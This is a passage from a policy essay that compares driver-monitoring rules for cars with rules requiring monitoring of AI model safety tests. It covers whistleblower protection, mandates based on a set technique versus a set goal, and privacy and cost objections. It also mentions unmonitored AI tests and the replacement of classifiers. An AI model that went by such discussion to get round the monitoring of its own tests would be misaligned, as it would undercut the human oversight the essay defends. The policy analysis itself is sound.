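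The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably cover someone on a safety team, but perhaps not an engineer who happened to notice that a monitor was off. To qualify, the two OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests would also have had to connect the missing monitors to a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. Other California laws protect more workers, mainly when they report suspected legal violations. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026.

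American vehicle law goes further by letting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) give a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects if they exceed $1 million. In 2021, NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai employee. A payment of that size can make up for a lost career, but it arrives years later and only if the regulator wins. None of these laws requires a test to stop while someone investigates the warning.

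### Do mandates make products safer?

It is too early to measure the effect of any of these monitoring rules on deaths or injuries. The EU's distraction warning became compulsory in all new cars only in July 2026, and China's standard has not taken effect. The Brake Report cites a Commission forecast that the EU's wider safety package could prevent more than 25,000 deaths and 140,000 serious injuries by 2038, but the package also includes automatic braking and other features that may account for most of the benefit.

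The Ford crashes suggest that monitoring requirements may bring only modest safety benefits. CBT News reports that the NTSB concluded both crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise. Ford pointed out that alcohol was a key factor, according to WardsAuto. In Fortune's *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety, because drivers rely on them too much. If she is right, a monitoring mandate mostly limits the harm from a feature that people buy for convenience.

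Critics of mandates expect companies to do the minimum, and the EU rule allows this. Carmakers propose where the test driver will look, and the standard test driver has no glasses, hat or beard, so a system could pass and still work poorly for many customers. Even so, a weak minimum can help where some companies would otherwise do much less. Tesla met Europe's 15-second limit on hands-off driving while it let some American drivers keep their hands off the wheel for three minutes.

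Drivers can also cheat monitoring systems. In 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clips to a Tesla's steering wheel and imitates a hand. A rule that requires only force on the wheel encourages such devices. A car that follows UN Regulation 157 is harder to fool because it needs two separate signs that the driver is available. The EU rule requires a failure warning if the camera detects no light, so covering the lens should trigger it, but the driver can ignore the warning and keep driving.

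Rules that specify a technique can become outdated. American standards still require a gear display that the driver can see, and NHTSA has had to propose an exemption for cars that have no driver. The UN updated its rules for automated lane keeping faster, raising the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h after two years. AI monitoring changes faster still. Anthropic replaced its weapons classifiers with a much cheaper design in about a year, which a law specifying the old design would have prevented. Article 55 avoids this problem by setting a goal instead of specifying a technique, but an inspector can check whether a recorder is running far more easily than whether a company has adequately reduced a risk. A sensible compromise is to require that some monitor covers every test of a dangerous capability and let the developer choose the monitor.

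Privacy is another objection. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the cabin camera the most contentious part of the EU's new rules. The rules forbid the distraction system from identifying the driver and limit the data it may keep. These restrictions protect drivers' privacy but leave researchers with less evidence about whether the warnings work.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. If developing and certifying a monitor costs $5 million, a carmaker that sells a million cars pays $5 per car, while one that sells 5,000 pays $1,000 per car. SB 53 and Article 55 largely avoid this problem because few small companies train models above their computing thresholds. But a company can build a dangerous agent on a powerful model that someone else trained, and a threshold based on training would not cover that company.
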